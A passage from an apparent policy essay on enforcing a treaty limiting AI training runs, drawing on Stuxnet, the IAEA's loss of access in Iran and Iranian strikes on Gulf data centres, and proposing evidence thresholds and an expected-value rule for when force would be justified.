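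Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges within a few months in late 2009 and early 2010, and the Institute for Science and International Security thought the Stuxnet worm was the likely cause. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years. Some outside analysts thought the delay was much shorter, since Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing throughout. The worm also spread beyond Natanz to about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran.

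Nobody is known to have died because of Stuxnet, and Iran did not respond with war. A Lieber Institute analysis notes that many people argue Stuxnet was a use of force, though no state has formally claimed this. The analysis argues that corrupting a rival's training data would usually fall below that level, but could still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Sabotage meant to make a government abandon a training run looks like such coercion, unless the government has already promised by treaty not to carry out such runs.

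Stuxnet worked for months partly because Iran's engineers mistook the damage for ordinary breakdowns. An AI developer saves copies of its model as it trains, so similar sabotage might delay it by only days or weeks.

### What inspectors lost in Iran after June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, the visit never took place, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

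The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. Before the war, inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost every day.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's most sensitive nuclear material, which was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day the bombing began. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Enriching it further to weapons grade would take relatively little work. In early February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the tunnels where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran did not agree.

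The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. The IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, advised on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. In the following weeks, strikes damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr power station.

By June 2026 Bushehr was the only site inspectors could visit, although the June 2025 attacks had spared 13 declared facilities. The agency could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether Iran had stopped enriching. Its assessment was the same on 13 November, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

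The attacks had some effect. In October, Grossi told the Security Council that his agency had seen no sign of repairs at the sites that were hit, but that satellites could not replace inspectors on the ground (RTTNews, *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judges that efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it negotiate away its programme "have not thus far succeeded".

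Iran now accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. In November, the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that the reward might tempt inspectors to spy. Other governments will have noticed that bombing began one day after an inspectorate reported a violation. Under an AI treaty with a first-strike clause, a host might shut inspectors out for fear that any adverse finding would lead to a missile strike.

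An airstrike on a data centre could leave rivals even worse informed. It would destroy chips, but the model's weights fit on a consumer drive, and outsiders could not tell whether an engineer had already taken a copy.

### The Gulf data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the attack as the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

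Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that one can take over when another fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes critically impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Customers lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) also lists payment services, transport systems and logistics networks among the services affected. The sites in the Emirates were still not working normally on 11 March.

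Iran claimed that the sites supported American military and intelligence work. No public evidence shows that any armed force was using those buildings. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* points out that the United States generally requires cloud companies to keep its government data in the country or on its bases.

The law of armed conflict, which applies however a war started, lets an attacker target a building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it brings a definite advantage. An attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television said the purpose of attacking the data centres was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, in Just Security's translation. If that translation is accurate, Iran attacked partly to find out whether the buildings were lawful targets, which the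 law requires an attacker to establish first. The Intercept (2026) translates the verb as "highlight", which would make the statement a justification for the attack.

Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the Iranian strikes probable war crimes. Just Security finds too little public information for a definite verdict. American and Israeli forces have faced similar questions because, according to Lawfare, they reportedly bombed at least two data centres on 5 March.

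Lawyers also disagree about buildings with both military and civilian users. The United States and Israel regard the whole building as a military target, so damage to the civilian servers inside doesn't count when judging whether an attack is proportionate. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks it does count, and that an attacker should choose a narrower method, such as a cyber operation, if one is feasible. Under both views, the attacker must consider people who would be hurt if, for example, a hospital lost its computer systems.

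These rules would apply to an attack under a first-strike clause, but they fit a training run badly. Just Security argues that a data centre's status as a target depends on present or planned military use, not on whether somebody once trained a military model there. A company training a commercial model beyond the treaty's limit might contribute nothing to military action, and its building would then be a civilian object that nobody may attack. Supporters of the clause could answer that a superintelligence is a weapon and the data centre is the factory, but they would have to establish before the attack that the run would produce a superintelligence.

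Buzatu stresses that outsiders can't see which job a cloud data centre is running at a given moment. A treaty's enforcers would face the same problem.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Hendrycks and colleagues rank attacks on AI projects by severity. A treaty would also need to specify the evidence required for each response. The table shows one way to do this.

| Response | Evidence needed | Harm if the suspicion is wrong |
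|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | One unexplained sign, such as an alarm from a power meter | Some embarrassment |
| Inspection | Two signs of different kinds, or an explanation that doesn't fit the records | Possible loss of secrets |
| Temporary halt | Good evidence that a large undeclared run is in progress, whoever ordered it | Days or weeks of lost computing |
| Sanctions and a ban on chip sales | A finding by inspectors, or refusal of both an inspection and a halt, plus proof of who is responsible | Economic damage and a lasting quarrel |
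| Cyber sabotage | Proof that these machines are doing the prohibited training, and knowledge of what else depends on them | Damage to lawful users and possible retaliation |
| Physical attack | All of the above, plus tests or documents showing that the model is dangerous, and good reason to think that no copy has left the site | Deaths, possible war and the end of inspections |

A more severe response requires a different kind of evidence. Even ten power readings from one building can't show how capable a model is or who ordered the run. To move from an inspection to sanctions, a government would need company records or witnesses. Before an attack, it would also need someone to have tested the model.

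A refusal should count as a reason to take the next step, but it doesn't prove a violation. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors when he no longer had the weapons they were looking for.

The temporary halt should come early because it does little damage and keeps the training run from advancing. Even if the cluster were in a country outside the treaty, members could tell their chip and software companies to stop servicing it, which needs no special legal right. If the host had broken a treaty obligation, the other members could also suspend some of their own obligations to it. International lawyers call such suspensions countermeasures, and the International Law Commission's articles bar countermeasures that use force.

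Diplomacy over Iran moved far too slowly to deal with a training run. After June 2025, the IAEA's board twice postponed reporting Iran's breach to the Security Council to give diplomacy more time, according to a statement by the UK government (2026). The board referred the matter in September 2026, about 15 months after finding the breach. An AI treaty would need deadlines measured in days for the first three steps, and members would have to accept those deadlines before anyone was under suspicion.

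Scher and colleagues also treat force as a last resort, but they don't require stronger evidence from a government that uses their emergency exception. It would be safer to hold every physical attack to the same standard of evidence, however little time remained.

### When force would be worth its cost

Suppose a government asks whether an attack would prevent more harm than it caused. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected violation is real, *e* the chance that force would stop it, *D* the harm this would avert, and *W* the cost of the resulting conflict. The expected benefit is *p* × *e* × *D*, while the attacker pays *W* whether or not the suspicion was right. Force is therefore worth its cost only if

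*p* > *W* ÷ (*e* × *D*)

If the conflict would do a fifth as much harm as it might avert (*W*/*D* = 0.2) and force would work half the time, the government should be more than 40 per cent sure of the violation before using force. If the conflict would do three-tenths as much harm, the threshold rises to 60 per cent.

| Cost of the conflict ÷ harm averted | Force works 25% of the time | 50% | 90% |
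|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 40% | 22% |
| 0.3 | Never | 60% | 33% |

In one of the earlier calculations, an alarm from a power meter had a 46 per cent chance of being right. That would be enough to justify an attack if *W*/*D* were 0.2 but not if it were 0.3, and nobody could measure the ratio accurately enough to tell 0.2 from 0.3.

Past attacks suggest that governments tend to overestimate *e*. After Israel destroyed the reactor at Osirak, Iraq built a larger nuclear programme. An attack on a training run works only if it stops the model from existing anywhere, so *e* falls sharply once a copy may have been moved off-site.

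*W* should include the loss of inspections as well as deaths and retaliation, and against a nuclear-armed host it could be enormous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for a nuclear first strike in which the prize must exceed the sum of the strike's cost and the expected damage from retaliation, divided by the chance of success. With invented numbers, if the strike costs 1 point and retaliation after a failed strike does 100 points of damage, the prize must exceed about 12 points when the chance of success is 90 per cent and 102 points when it is 50 per cent. An attacker that somewhat overestimates its chances could therefore strike when the prize is too small to justify it.

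The rule also compares force with doing nothing, although a government usually has other choices. Suppose pressure on the host would end the run 30 per cent of the time with almost no harm, and an attack would succeed 50 per cent of the time but rule out a negotiated halt. The attack adds only 20 percentage points to the chance of ending the run. With *W*/*D* at 0.2, the government would have to be more than 100 per cent sure, so it should never attack. The legal requirement of necessity leads to much the same result.

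A serious objection to the rule is that nobody can estimate *D*. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three things that a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI could give any country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose that if all three were true the harm would be 100 times the cost of a war. A government today could defensibly think each of them 80 per cent likely, given the ones before, or only 20 per cent likely. At 80 per cent, *D* would be about 51 times the cost of the war, and if force would work half the time, the government could justify an attack when it was only 4 per cent sure of a violation. At 20 per cent, *D* would be less than the cost of the war, and the government would never attack.

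Fear of human extinction makes this worse, because a large enough *D* justifies an attack on almost any suspicion. *D* should therefore be the harm of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that this particular run would cause it. If extinction were 100 times as bad as the war, and one prohibited run in 100 would lead to it, *D* would only equal *W*, and even certainty about the violation would not justify force.

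Supporters of a first-strike clause can reply that a government that waits is also guessing about *D*, and that delay carries its own risk. In Gan's illustrative scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating the work of AI engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. It takes 15 months to get halfway, and three-quarters of the risk of catastrophe falls in the last three months. Evidence from the sixteenth month may be much better than evidence from the tenth, but the government would have far less time to act on it.

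The same arithmetic shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that *D* is 100 points, *W* is 20, the government is 50 per cent sure, and an attack today would work half the time. Attacking now has an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 5 points. Now suppose that a ten-day inspection would settle the matter, but would reduce the chance of a successful attack to 40 per cent. Half the time, the inspectors would find nothing and there would be no war. The other half, the government would attack and gain 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 points. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 10 points, twice that from attacking now. Waiting is better unless the chance of success would fall below 30 per cent. A temporary halt would prevent any fall, if inspectors could confirm that the chips had stopped and that nobody had moved the weights.
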